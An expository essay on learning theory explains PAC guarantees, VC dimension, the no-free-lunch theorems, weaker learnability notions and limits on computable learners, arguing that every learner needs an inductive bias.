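# Why PAC-Learning Guarantees Are Not Enough for General Learning, and What Inductive Bias Must Add

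## What a PAC guarantee promises and what it takes as given

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what a machine can learn from examples and how many examples it needs. Its central idea is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Later researchers connected it to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had published in 1971. A PAC guarantee is a theorem that gives a number of examples sufficient for a learning method to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of that of the best rule in a given set. The same number is enough whatever distribution the data come from. The set is called the hypothesis class, and someone has to choose it before the data arrive.

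The guarantee is strong and assumes little when the hypothesis class is small, but it is empty when the class contains all possible rules. No cleverer method can avoid this, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner fails on some problem that another learner would solve. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is something that makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. The simplest way to supply one is to restrict the hypothesis class.

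### Learning from labelled examples

The basic setting is supervised classification, in which a learner receives inputs with their correct labels and must produce a rule for labelling new inputs. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives an example. Suppose a man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. The learner does not know these limits. It must guess the rule from the heights and weights of randomly chosen men, each labelled 1 for medium build or 0 for anything else.

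Formally, an unknown probability distribution D determines how often each pair of input and label occurs. The training sample S consists of m labelled inputs, each drawn independently from D. A hypothesis h is any function from inputs to labels. Its true error, L_D(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new draw from D, and its sample error, L_S(h), is the fraction of the training sample that it mislabels. The goal is a low true error, but the learner can compute only the sample error.

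The obvious method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. Without some restriction on the candidates, it can fail badly. For example, a rule could store every height and weight labelled "medium" in the sample and answer "not medium" to everything else. ERM could select this rule because it makes no errors on the sample. But if heights and weights vary continuously, no new man will match a stored entry exactly, so the rule will be wrong about every new man of medium build.

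The usual remedy is to restrict ERM to a hypothesis class H chosen in advance. A natural choice here is the class of rectangles in the height-weight plane with sides parallel to the axes. Blumer and colleagues' learner outputs the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

### The definition

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) wanted a model of learning as precise as the models of mechanical calculation on which computability theory rests. He counted a program as learned if a machine had acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. His learner could call a routine that supplied random positive examples of a concept, and could query an oracle to check whether any input it chose was an instance of that concept.

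Valiant calls a class of programs learnable if a single algorithm works for every program in the class and every distribution of positive examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must find a program in the same class that never accepts an input wrongly and that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the true instances. It must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The number h, which is different from the hypothesis h, sets both how accurate the answer must be and how reliably the algorithm must find it. Valiant noted that two separate numbers would be more precise, and later authors use two. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces the name "PAC" to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird.

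The version that most courses now teach leaves out the oracle and treats running time as a separate question. A hypothesis class H is agnostically PAC learnable if there is a learning method A and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, for every distribution D, and for every sample of at least m(ε, δ) examples,

Pr[ L_D(A(S)) ≤ min over h in H of L_D(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The smallest m(ε, δ) that works is the sample complexity of the class.

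ε is the accuracy parameter: how far the learner's true error may lie above the best error available in H. It cannot be zero, because a finite sample will always miss some fine detail of D. δ is the probability of failure, and it cannot be zero either, since by bad luck all the men in the sample might have the same height and weight. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 samples in 100 lead the learner to a rule no more than five percentage points worse than the best in the class. Sterkenburg warns against a common misreading here. The probability belongs to the method before it draws the sample. Strictly speaking, it is not a probability that the particular rule one ends up holding is a good one.

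"Agnostic" means the definition makes no assumption about whether H contains a perfect rule. In the older and easier case, called realizable, some hypothesis in H has zero true error, and the requirement becomes an absolute standard, L_D(A(S)) ≤ ε. The rectangle learner's problem is realizable only because the example stipulates that medium build is a rectangle.

The definition quantifies m(ε, δ) before D, so the same sample size has to work for every distribution, including the hardest. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, notes that a practitioner can be sure the bound applies, because it depends only on things she controls or can observe. Sutherland also notes that this standard is extremely pessimistic, and that somebody who knows more about D may be able to prove that far fewer examples are enough.

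### How many examples a finite class needs

The proof is short for a finite class H in the realizable case, where some hypothesis in H makes no mistakes. ERM therefore always outputs a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample. A hypothesis is bad if its true error exceeds ε, so the learner can fail only if a bad hypothesis labels every example in the sample correctly by chance.

Take one bad hypothesis and one example. The chance that the hypothesis labels the example correctly is less than 1 − ε.

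If we draw m examples independently, the chances multiply, so the bad hypothesis fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. This is never more than e^(−εm).

The guarantee has to cover every bad hypothesis, not just one. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class, so the probability that at least one of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm).

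Finally, require this to be no more than δ and take logarithms:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The contents of the hypotheses play no part in the argument. It uses only their number, and the fact that the learner fixed the list before drawing the sample. (A list drawn up afterwards could include a rule tailored to the sample, like the stored entries above, and the multiplication in the second step would no longer apply to it.)

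The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the class size, so large classes need surprisingly few extra examples. At ε = 0.05, doubling the number of hypotheses requires about 14 more examples, and cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million requires about 184 more. The proof divides δ equally among the hypotheses, but unequal shares also work if they add up to δ. Bounds weighted by description length use such unequal shares.

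The agnostic case requires more examples. In the realizable case, a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis. If every hypothesis makes some mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates, and distinguishing a rule with 30% error from one with 35% takes many more observations than finding one mistake. The proof requires every hypothesis's sample error to be within ε/2 of its true error. ERM's choice then looks at most ε/2 better than it is, and the best hypothesis looks at most ε/2 worse, so their true errors differ by at most ε. Random fluctuation in a sample of size m shrinks only like 1/√m, so the required number of examples grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Sutherland gives the bound for finite classes as (2/ε²) · ln((|H| + 1)/δ).

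### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Rectangles are easy to learn, even though the class is infinite and the formula above is therefore useless for it. Blumer and colleagues imagine four strips just inside the edges of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4. Once the sample contains a point in every strip, the region the learner's rectangle misses has a total probability of less than ε. With probability 1 − δ, (4/ε) · ln(4/δ) examples are enough for this. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 480 men.

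Such a class is manageable because it can label a given set of points in only a limited number of ways. The standard measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of 0s and 1s to the points, some hypothesis in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one.

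Intervals on a line are a simple example. Each hypothesis labels the points inside some interval 1 and all other points 0. For the points 3 and 7, the interval from 2 to 4 contains only 3, the interval from 6 to 8 contains only 7, the interval from 2 to 8 contains both, and the interval from 10 to 11 contains neither. Intervals can produce all four labelings, so they shatter the pair. If we add a third point at 5, no interval contains 3 and 7 but not 5, and the same problem arises for any three points. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2. For axis-aligned rectangles in the plane it is 4. For unions of up to s intervals it is 2s, and with no limit on the number of intervals it is infinite.

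There are infinitely many intervals, but on 100 given points they produce only 5,051 different labellings, out of roughly 10^30 possible ones. With some extra work, a version of the counting argument can count labellings instead of hypotheses. Blumer and colleagues proved that, leaving aside trivial classes and a mild technical condition, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sutherland's current statement of the theorem adds that the same classes are learnable in the agnostic and realizable settings, and that ERM learns every class that any method can learn. Srebro summarizes the idea in *PAC Learning and VC Theory II* by saying that learning starts at the point where the class can no longer fit every possible pattern.

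Intuitively, the "only if" half holds because seeing the labels of some points in a shattered set doesn't help the learner predict the rest. If the learner has seen the labels of half the points, then for every assignment of labels to the other half, the class contains a hypothesis that agrees with it and is consistent with the labels seen. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters a set twice as large as any given sample, so this problem arises at every sample size.

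For a class of VC dimension d in the realizable case, Blumer and colleagues show that any method that picks a hypothesis in the class with no mistakes on the sample needs at most the larger of (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) examples. For rectangles at the same settings this is about 5,130, more than ten times the 480 that the direct argument gives, so general bounds of this kind can be quite loose. The linear dependence on d is unavoidable, though, because Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) + d/ε examples in the worst case, which matches the upper bound except for a factor of ln(1/ε).

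For many familiar classes, the VC dimension roughly equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this does not hold in general. Sterkenburg cites the class of sine curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension, because a wave with a high enough frequency can match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points.

### Two cases worked through

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before, let H contain every rule that a program of at most 1,000 bits can compute in some fixed programming language. There are fewer than 2^1001 such programs, so ln|H| is at most about 693.8. Adding ln(1/δ) (about 4.6) and dividing by 0.05 gives 13,969. So if some program this short gets every case right, about 14,000 examples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, one that is at least 95% accurate.

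This bound holds for a class of up to 2 × 10^301 programs, including every decision procedure that fits in 125 bytes. It covers only the number of examples, not the computation. Trying every program would be infeasible, and some never halt. If no program in the class is perfect, Sutherland's agnostic bound applies instead, and the required number of examples rises to about 559,000.

For the second case, let H contain all Boolean functions of 20 bits, meaning every way of assigning a 0 or a 1 to each 20-bit string. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such strings and therefore 2^1,048,576 functions, so ln|H| is about 726,817 and the bound is roughly 14.5 million examples.

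Only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. If all are equally likely, someone who has drawn 14.5 million labelled examples should expect to have seen all but about one of them. A lookup table would then work as well as any learner. The guarantee is true but useless, because it takes effect only when almost nothing is left to predict.

The bound is loose here, but tightening it does not help. If the true function is picked at random from the class, the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest, so on average it will be wrong on about half of the inputs it has not seen. To get its error down to 5%, it must already have seen nine in ten inputs. With uniform random draws, this takes about 2.4 million examples, which is still more than twice the number of inputs.

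### What the bound covers and what it leaves open

The second class looks hopeless and the first looks wonderful, but the comparison so far leaves out half of the learner's error. Write ĥ for the hypothesis that the learner outputs. Its true error splits into two parts:

L_D(ĥ) = [min over h in H of L_D(h)] + [L_D(ĥ) − min over h in H of L_D(h)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is the error of the best hypothesis in the class. The second is the estimation error, the amount by which the learner's error exceeds that of the best hypothesis. PAC theory bounds the estimation error, which shrinks with more data or a smaller class. The approximation error depends only on how well the class suits the problem, so more data does not reduce it.

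The class of all 20-bit functions has zero approximation error whenever some function determines the labels, since that function is in the class, but its estimation error makes it useless. The class of programs of at most 1,000 bits has the opposite problem, because its approximation error can be very large. Suppose again that the true function is picked at random from all functions of 20 bits and that all inputs are equally likely. Any single program will then agree with it on very nearly half of the inputs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one program in the class gets more than 52% of the inputs right is below 10^−62. After 559,000 examples, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the learner's accuracy is within five percentage points of the best program's in the class, but the learner will still do hardly better than random guessing.

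The functions people want to learn are not random picks, and a short program does very well for some of them. This is a fact about the world and those functions, not a consequence of the theorem.

The VC dimension also doesn't help to tell a suitable class from an unsuitable one. Sutherland shows this by taking any class with labels +1 and −1 and multiplying every hypothesis by an arbitrary fixed function f with the same labels. This flips the labels at fixed points, so distinct labelings stay distinct, and the new class shatters the same sets and has the same VC dimension. If the original class consists of intervals and f is set by a coin toss at every point, the new class consists of scrambled rules that nobody would think to try. Yet the two classes have the same capacity and the same sample-size guarantee. They differ only in approximation error, and which class has the lower error depends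 on the problem.

The guarantee also assumes that all the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution D, and it bounds the learner's error only on future draws from that same D. The proof for finite classes used independence when it multiplied the chances together. The guarantee holds "for every distribution" in the sense that D may be any distribution, as long as it stays the same between training and use. Suppose the learner's rectangle leaves out a strip that holds 4% of the men in the population it sampled. In a population of taller men, the same strip might hold 40%, and the guarantee would not cover the result. Even with D fixed, the error is an average, so a rule with 5% error may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the draws.

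Sterkenburg discusses an objection by the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who argues that people form beliefs to act on them, and that their actions can change the distribution from which they drew their conclusions. Sterkenburg accepts the point and treats it as a limit on the theory's scope. That seems right, but the limit is substantial for any learner whose predictions affect what happens next.

Within that scope, the hypothesis class still has to be chosen. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who complained in 1999 that the theoretical results offer no guidance on how to choose it. Sterkenburg agrees, but replies that a guarantee relative to a class is still worth having, because it shows somebody who already knows something about a problem how to proceed. Valiant had seen a related difficulty from the start. If the learnable classes are as limited as his results suggested,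 he wrote, then a human teacher who wants a machine to acquire complicated concepts would have to identify the simpler ones along the way, name them and put them in order, much as a programmer does. The theorem holds no matter who picks the class or how badly they pick it, so it cannot settle who or what should make the choice.

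## Why every learner needs some restriction

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began to publish in the 1990s, show that no method working from data alone can do at least as well as its rivals on every problem. If one could, there would be no need to choose a hypothesis class.

### A three-day example

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the idea with an example about oatmeal. Someone eats a bowl every morning for three days and predicts before each breakfast whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results from earlier days. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction method must give a prediction for each of seven situations (the first morning, two possible pasts on the second and four on the third), so there are 2^7 = 128 possible methods.

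A method's error is the fraction of its three predictions that are wrong. Each of the 128 methods has error 0 in exactly one history, 1/3 in three histories, 2/3 in three, and 1 in the remaining one.

For any fixed method, exactly one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses. For the pattern right, wrong, right, the first day must match the method's prediction, the second must contradict it, and the third must match again. The eight histories therefore correspond one to one to the eight patterns of hits and misses. One pattern contains no misses, three contain one, three contain two and one contains three. This is true whatever the method predicts, so expecting tomorrow to be like today, expecting the opposite and always answering T all produce the same error counts, spread over different histories. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate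 of 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

The same thing happens in classification. Suppose three yes-or-no features (temperature, color and smell) determine whether a bowl is tasty. There are then eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which leaves four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last.

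### The theorem and its proof

These examples treat all possible worlds alike, an assumption one can fairly question. The version of the theorem in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* does not rely on that assumption. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of that version.

Let A be any method for learning 0/1 labels on a domain X, and let the sample size m be smaller than half the number of points in X. Then there is a distribution D and a function f with L_D(f) = 0 such that

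Pr[ L_D(A(S)) > 1/8 ] ≥ 1/7.

The learner fails to find a rule that makes no errors even though one exists, namely f, so noise in the labels does not cause the failure.

The proof starts with any set C of 2m points in the domain. There are 2^(2m) ways to label these points, and each labeling is a possible target. Each target f defines a distribution that draws points uniformly from C and labels them according to f.

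For a fixed draw of m inputs, the learner sees at most m different points, so at least half of C remains unseen. For any unseen point v, we can pair the targets so that the two in each pair differ only in their label for v. Both targets in a pair give the learner the same training sample, so it outputs the same hypothesis for both. That hypothesis is right about v for one target and wrong for the other, so the learner's error at v, averaged over all targets, is exactly 1/2.

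The unseen points carry at least half of the probability, and the average error on each is 1/2, so the average error over C is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, even if the learner gets every seen point right. This bound holds for every draw of inputs, so it also holds on average over draws. Since the expected error averaged over targets is at least 1/4, at least one target must have an expected error of 1/4 or more.

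The last step is to turn the expected error into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error for this target exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 when this happens and at most 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p ≥ 1/7.

The particular constants do not matter much. The average of 1/4 is exact when m is 1, and it rises to about 0.30 for large m because random draws repeat some points. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, runs essentially the same argument with d points in place of 2m and gets an average error of at least (1/2)(d − m)/d, which approaches 1/2 as d grows. On an infinite domain there is no limit on d. For any sample size, some target leaves the learner hardly better off than a coin-tosser, so no number of examples is enough to PAC learn the class of all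 functions on such a domain. (The proof needs all the labelings of C and nothing else, so it works for any class that shatters a set of 2m points. This completes the argument that a class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable.)

There are just over a million 20-bit strings. For any learning method, there is a target function on these strings that leaves the method with at least a one-in-seven chance of an error above 12.5%, even after half a million examples. But ERM over a class containing that target and 999 other functions needs only 231 examples to reach 5% error with 99% confidence. The target's difficulty therefore depends on the method used to learn it.

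### Whether all learners are equivalent

Wolpert draws a stronger conclusion about off-training-set error, which counts only mistakes on inputs absent from the training sample. When all possible targets are weighted equally, this error has the same distribution for every learning method. Wolpert (2021) explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the usual error measure mixes two abilities, recalling the examples and generalizing from them. The equality fails under that measure because a method that contradicts the labels it has just seen does worse than one that repeats them.

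Wolpert's summary is that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". For example, cross-validation tests each learning method on data held out from its training and chooses the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. In Wolpert's view, the two are equally justified a priori. He does not claim that they do equally well in practice, only that preferring either one requires some assumption about the targets.

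The obvious objection is to the equal weights. Giving every target the same weight amounts to picking the target at random, so the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest, as with the 20-bit functions in the previous section. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who describe this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". We should expect all learners to be equally good in such a universe.

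Wolpert answers that anyone who rejects the uniform weighting must put another prior in its place, and that, loosely speaking, as many priors favor method A over method B as the reverse. The uniform prior is then the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the problem up a level, because counting priors gives them all equal weight. They also think that Wolpert's critics conceded too much by trying to show that the real world is regular, since this accepts the burden of proof. In their view, Wolpert should have to justify the uniform weighting because his conclusion depends on it. They doubt that a distribution over all possible learning problems makes sense, either as somebody's degrees of belief or as a physical chance with which the universe produces problems.

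This seems to dispose of the claim that all learners are equally good, but only by removing a reason to believe it. It doesn't give a reason to trust any particular learner.

Wolpert stresses that the theorems leave some "free lunches". They compare learners in isolation, so they do not rule out gains from combining several. Suppose someone copies, each day, whichever of two forecasters has the better record so far. If one forecaster is always right and the other is always wrong, the copier is wrong on the first day at most. Wolpert notes that guarantees of this kind need no probabilities, though they weaken as the number of forecasters grows. The guarantees are also relative to the available forecasters, so someone still has to choose which ones to consult.

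Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker claim that survives the objection: for every method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. In other words, no universal learner exists. The proof above establishes this without assuming anything about how likely the targets are. It averages over them only as a way of counting. If the average error is at least 1/4, then the error on some target must be at least 1/4, even if nobody ever encounters that target.

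Most of the targets in the no-free-lunch average have no pattern, and a learner that fails only on those might be as general as anyone could want. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a single bias of this kind, towards problems structured enough to be compressible. That would still be a bias, and it needs to be justified.

### Weaker guarantees

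Another option is to weaken the guarantee. A PAC guarantee fixes the number of examples, m, before the target or the distribution is known, and the proof depends on this order, since the bad target is chosen after m is fixed. If m can also depend on the target or the distribution, more classes become learnable.

| Guarantee | What the number of examples may depend on | Which classes have it |
|---|---|---|
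| PAC learnability | ε and δ | Classes of finite VC dimension |
| Non-uniform learnability | ε, δ and the target | Countable unions of classes of finite VC dimension |
| Consistency | ε, δ, the target and the distribution | Every class, on any countable domain or Euclidean space |

The guarantee in the last row is very weak, although it covers even the class of all functions and so seems to escape the no-free-lunch theorem.

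### Consistency and memorization

A learner is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its error approaches the lowest error any function could achieve as the sample size increases. The Memorize rule is universally consistent on any countable domain, meaning one whose points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It stores the training sample and, for each input that appeared there, predicts the label that appeared with it most often. For any other input, it predicts 0.

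Suppose first that the labels contain no noise, and let p_i be the probability of the i-th point. After m examples, the chance that this point has not yet turned up is (1 − p_i)^m. Memorize can be wrong only about points that have not turned up, so its expected error is at most

p_1(1 − p_1)^m + p_2(1 − p_2)^m + p_3(1 − p_3)^m + …

For any fixed distribution, this sum goes to zero as m grows, because a finite number of points carries nearly all of the probability and each of them eventually appears in the sample. These points also appear repeatedly, so even if the labels are noisy, the majority label at each point eventually becomes the more probable one.

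The rule for "medium build" in the previous section, which stored heights and weights, failed because examples from a continuous domain never repeat. In a countable domain they eventually do, so Memorize is universally consistent there. This covers every text, picture or program that a computer can store, because each is a finite string of bits and the set of all such strings is countable.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. There are about 2 × 10^90 strings of 300 bits. If all are equally likely, a trillion examples cover a fraction of about 5 × 10^−79 of them, and Memorize answers 0 on the rest, whatever the examples were. It is consistent even though it never generalizes from one input to another. People must therefore mean something other than consistency when they say that a machine has learned something from examples.

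Better methods exist for continuous domains. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that universally consistent learning is possible with local averages, according to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020). One such method gives an input the majority label among its nearest neighbors in the sample. These methods generalize, but their guarantee is no stronger, because of a no-free-lunch theorem about speed. For every learner and every rate of decline, however slow, there is a distribution with a perfect rule on which the learner's expected error is at or above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. Someone who knows only that a method is consistent therefore can't tell whether a billion examples are nearly enough or far too few.

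### Letting the sample size depend on the target

Non-uniform learnability lies between the two. The number of examples needed may now depend on the target hypothesis, so complicated targets may need more examples than simple ones. For any given target, though, the same number must be enough for every distribution of inputs.

Suppose the hypotheses form a countable list h_1, h_2, h_3 and so on, and one of them is perfect. A learner can go through the list in order and accept the first hypothesis h_i that labels m(i) examples correctly, where Soloveichik sets

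m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)) / ε,

rounded up to a whole number. This is the union bound from the previous section with unequal shares of δ. Hypothesis i gets a share proportional to 1/i², and the constant π²/6 makes the shares add up to δ. A hypothesis further down the list has to pass a longer test, because there were more chances for a bad one to get through before it.

At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs at most 379 examples if the perfect hypothesis is h_1000, and at most 655 if it is the millionth on the list. The learner can determine when to stop, although the number of examples it will need is not known in advance.

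Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved in 1994 that a class is non-uniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. Given such a union, the learner can work through the classes in order, much as it did with single hypotheses.

For the converse, suppose some learner learns the class H non-uniformly. Set ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/10, and let H_n contain every hypothesis in H for which n examples are enough. Each hypothesis needs only finitely many examples, so H is the union of H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on. No H_n can shatter 2n points. If one did, the no-free-lunch proof would supply a target in H_n on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, more than the 1/10 the guarantee allows. So every H_n has finite VC dimension.

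The class of all functions on an infinite domain is not a union of this kind. Suppose it were, and let d_n be the VC dimension of the n-th class in the union. We can choose disjoint blocks of points from the domain, with d_n + 1 points in the n-th block. The n-th class cannot shatter a set that large, so some labeling of the n-th block is produced by none of its hypotheses. Consider a function that has this missing labeling on every block. For every n, it differs from each hypothesis in the n-th class somewhere on the n-th block, so it belongs to none of the classes. This contradicts the assumption that their union contains every function.

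Non-uniform learning is an improvement because it covers infinitely many classes of growing capacity without anyone having to set a limit in advance. But it replaces the choice of a class with the choice of an order for the hypotheses, and the theorem provides no guidance on that choice. The order matters because, with 379 examples, the guarantee covers only about the first thousand hypotheses on the list. Any hypothesis can be placed in that range, but only by leaving others out.

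### Three learning rates

Neither consistency nor non-uniform learnability determines how fast the error falls for a given data distribution. Bousquet and colleagues argue that practitioners observe this rate when they keep the distribution fixed, add examples and plot the error. The PAC bound instead takes the worst distribution separately for each sample size, so it can decline slowly even if the error falls quickly for every individual distribution.

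In their model, a class is learnable at a rate R if some learner has an expected error of at most C · R(cn) after n examples for every distribution on which hypotheses in the class get arbitrarily close to zero error. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They prove that every class with at least three hypotheses either has a best possible rate that is exponential (e^(−n)) or linear (1/n), or requires arbitrarily slow rates.

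Thresholds show the difference between exponential and linear rates. A threshold hypothesis labels every number from t upwards 1 and every smaller number 0. If the inputs are whole numbers, the learner has located the threshold well enough once it has seen the closest input on each side that has nonzero probability. Each of these two inputs has a fixed probability, so the chance of missing either one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, n. If the inputs are real numbers, there may always be closer points to see. With a uniform distribution, the gap between the closest examples on either side of the threshold shrinks like 1/n. The class of all functions on an infinite domain is in the slowest category.

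A class with infinite VC dimension can still be learnable. Bousquet and colleagues describe a domain divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, where each hypothesis assigns label 1 to some points in a single block and 0 to everything else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no PAC guarantee is possible. But a learner can answer 0 until it sees an example with label 1. That example identifies the block and leaves only finitely many hypotheses, so the class is learnable at an exponential rate.

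The three cases differ in how long an opponent could keep the learner guessing. A Littlestone tree is an infinite tree with an input at each branching point and a branch for each label, 0 and 1, where every finite path agrees with some hypothesis in the class. If the class has no Littlestone tree, the rate is exponential. If it has one, the rate depends on whether it also has an infinite tree that presents one input at the top, two at the next level, then three, and so on, with a branch for every possible labeling. The rate is linear if the class has no tree of this second kind and arbitrarily slow if it does.

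This is a good answer to the complaint that PAC theory is too pessimistic. It is less useful for deciding how much data to collect, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution and may be enormous. An exponential rate can take effect after a hundred examples or after 10^90. The results so far also cover only the case where the class contains rules with arbitrarily small error. The trichotomy gives a new way to compare classes, but the learner still needs a class that suits the problem.

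### Learners that are computer programs

The proofs so far treat a learner as a mathematical function from samples to hypotheses, whether or not a program can compute it. A learner that runs on a machine must be computable. The class of all computable functions seems a natural hypothesis class. It consists of all labelings for which some program halts on every input with the right answer, so it includes any classification rule that anybody could ever use. There are only countably many programs, so the class is countable and therefore non-uniformly learnable by the list method above.

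But no program can carry out that method. The learner has to run each candidate on the examples, but some candidates never halt, and no program can tell in general which ones.

Soloveichik describes a learner that runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Program i has to label m(i) examples correctly, and the learner outputs the first program that passes its test. The search always ends, because some program computes the target, and with probability at least 1 − δ the output has an error below ε. But the learner may need more examples than the right program's own test requires. If that program comes early in the list but is very slow, the learner can't wait for it, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will finish. It therefore moves on to later candidates, whose tests require more examples.

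No computable learner can avoid this waste. For any such learner, Soloveichik constructs a target for which no bound on the number of examples holds across all distributions. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for every number m there is a distribution on which the learner draws more than m examples with probability about 88%.

In the construction, the target simulates the learner. Each input encodes the settings ε and δ, a number m, the size d of a group of points and a position within that group. The target's program tries all 2^d labelings of the group, computes how likely the learner is to request more than m examples under each, and uses the labeling that makes this most likely. Since the learner is a program, the target is one too. A learner with access to an oracle for the halting problem would avoid this problem, because it could skip the programs that never finish, and it would need at most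 m(i) examples for a target at position i. The obstacle is therefore entirely computational, since the examples would be statistically sufficient.

The class of all computable functions is non-uniformly learnable, but not by any computable learner that itself determines when it has seen enough examples.

*A Universal Learning Algorithm* (Goldreich and Ron, 1997) shows, however, that a single algorithm can, for every concept class, match the running time of the best algorithm for that class up to a constant factor. The algorithm adapts Leonid Levin's method for search problems by running all possible learning algorithms side by side and checking their outputs on fresh examples. The published version also claimed that the number of examples was optimal at the same time. Goldreich and Ron withdrew this stronger claim on their web page in October 2008, because Soloveichik's theorem shows that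 it cannot hold.

An algorithm that nearly equals the best learner for every class is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because even the best learner fails on the class of all functions on a large domain. In Levin's scheme, an algorithm whose program is L bits long gets roughly 2^(−L) of the computing time. If the best learner for some class takes 1,000 bits to write down, the combined algorithm can therefore be slower by a constant factor of about 10^301. With any realistic amount of computing time, the combined algorithm is strongly biased towards algorithms that have short programs.

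In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) studies a different task, predicting an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s bit by bit. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. The predictor and the initial string it has seen by that point then determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many initial strings, so each predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

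Every predictor also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite and succeeds only where the original fails. No predictor is the best, because given any predictor and any countable list of further sequences, one can build another that succeeds on everything the old one did and on the whole list. The new predictor alternates between the old predictor and a lookup in the list, switching every time it makes a mistake. If either strategy would eventually be right all the time, the switching eventually stops.

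Belot also considers a less demanding definition of success, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all predictions goes to zero. Each predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these sequences still form what topologists call a meagre set. A set is meagre if, when two players take turns adding a string of bits to a sequence, the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of the set. Here, the second player can do so by adding bits that contradict the predictor, at each turn adding at least as many as there are bits already in the sequence. After each of these turns, at least half of all predictions have been mistakes, so the share of mistakes can't go to zero.

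Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to Wolpert applies to some of this, because calling a predictor's failures far more common than its successes counts all sequences alike, and nearly all of them are patternless. Belot's results are more convincing when he requires both the predictor and the sequence to be computable, since every sequence then has a pattern that some program can reproduce. The evil twins remain, every computable predictor still has a computable rival that does strictly better, and the successes still form a rare set, in a computable version of the same sense of "rare". Hilary Putnam had seen the central point in the 1960s. For any learning machine, one can define a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the machine predicts. If the machine is computable, so is the sequence, and another machine can easily predict it.

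Requiring the learner to be a program also affects methods that seem unbeatable in theory. *Mechanical Turkeys* (2023) considers a learner who ranks a countable set of hypotheses by plausibility and always predicts from the most plausible one that still fits the data. Whichever hypothesis is true, the learner will eventually settle on it for good. A Bayesian who gives every hypothesis some positive prior probability will likewise become arbitrarily confident in the true one. Both strategies do less well when they have to be computable. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, show that the problem is not limited to the class of all computable functions. When examples arrive one at a time, even some fairly simple classes are learnable in principle but have no computable learner.

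Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, reach the same limit starting from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include every computable source of data can in principle learn any of them, but no program can implement it. They also show that no computable learner can learn all computable data, whether or not it uses explicit hypotheses. Even someone who is sure that the world is computable, and is not interested in patternless targets, has to decide which computable patterns a learning program will miss.

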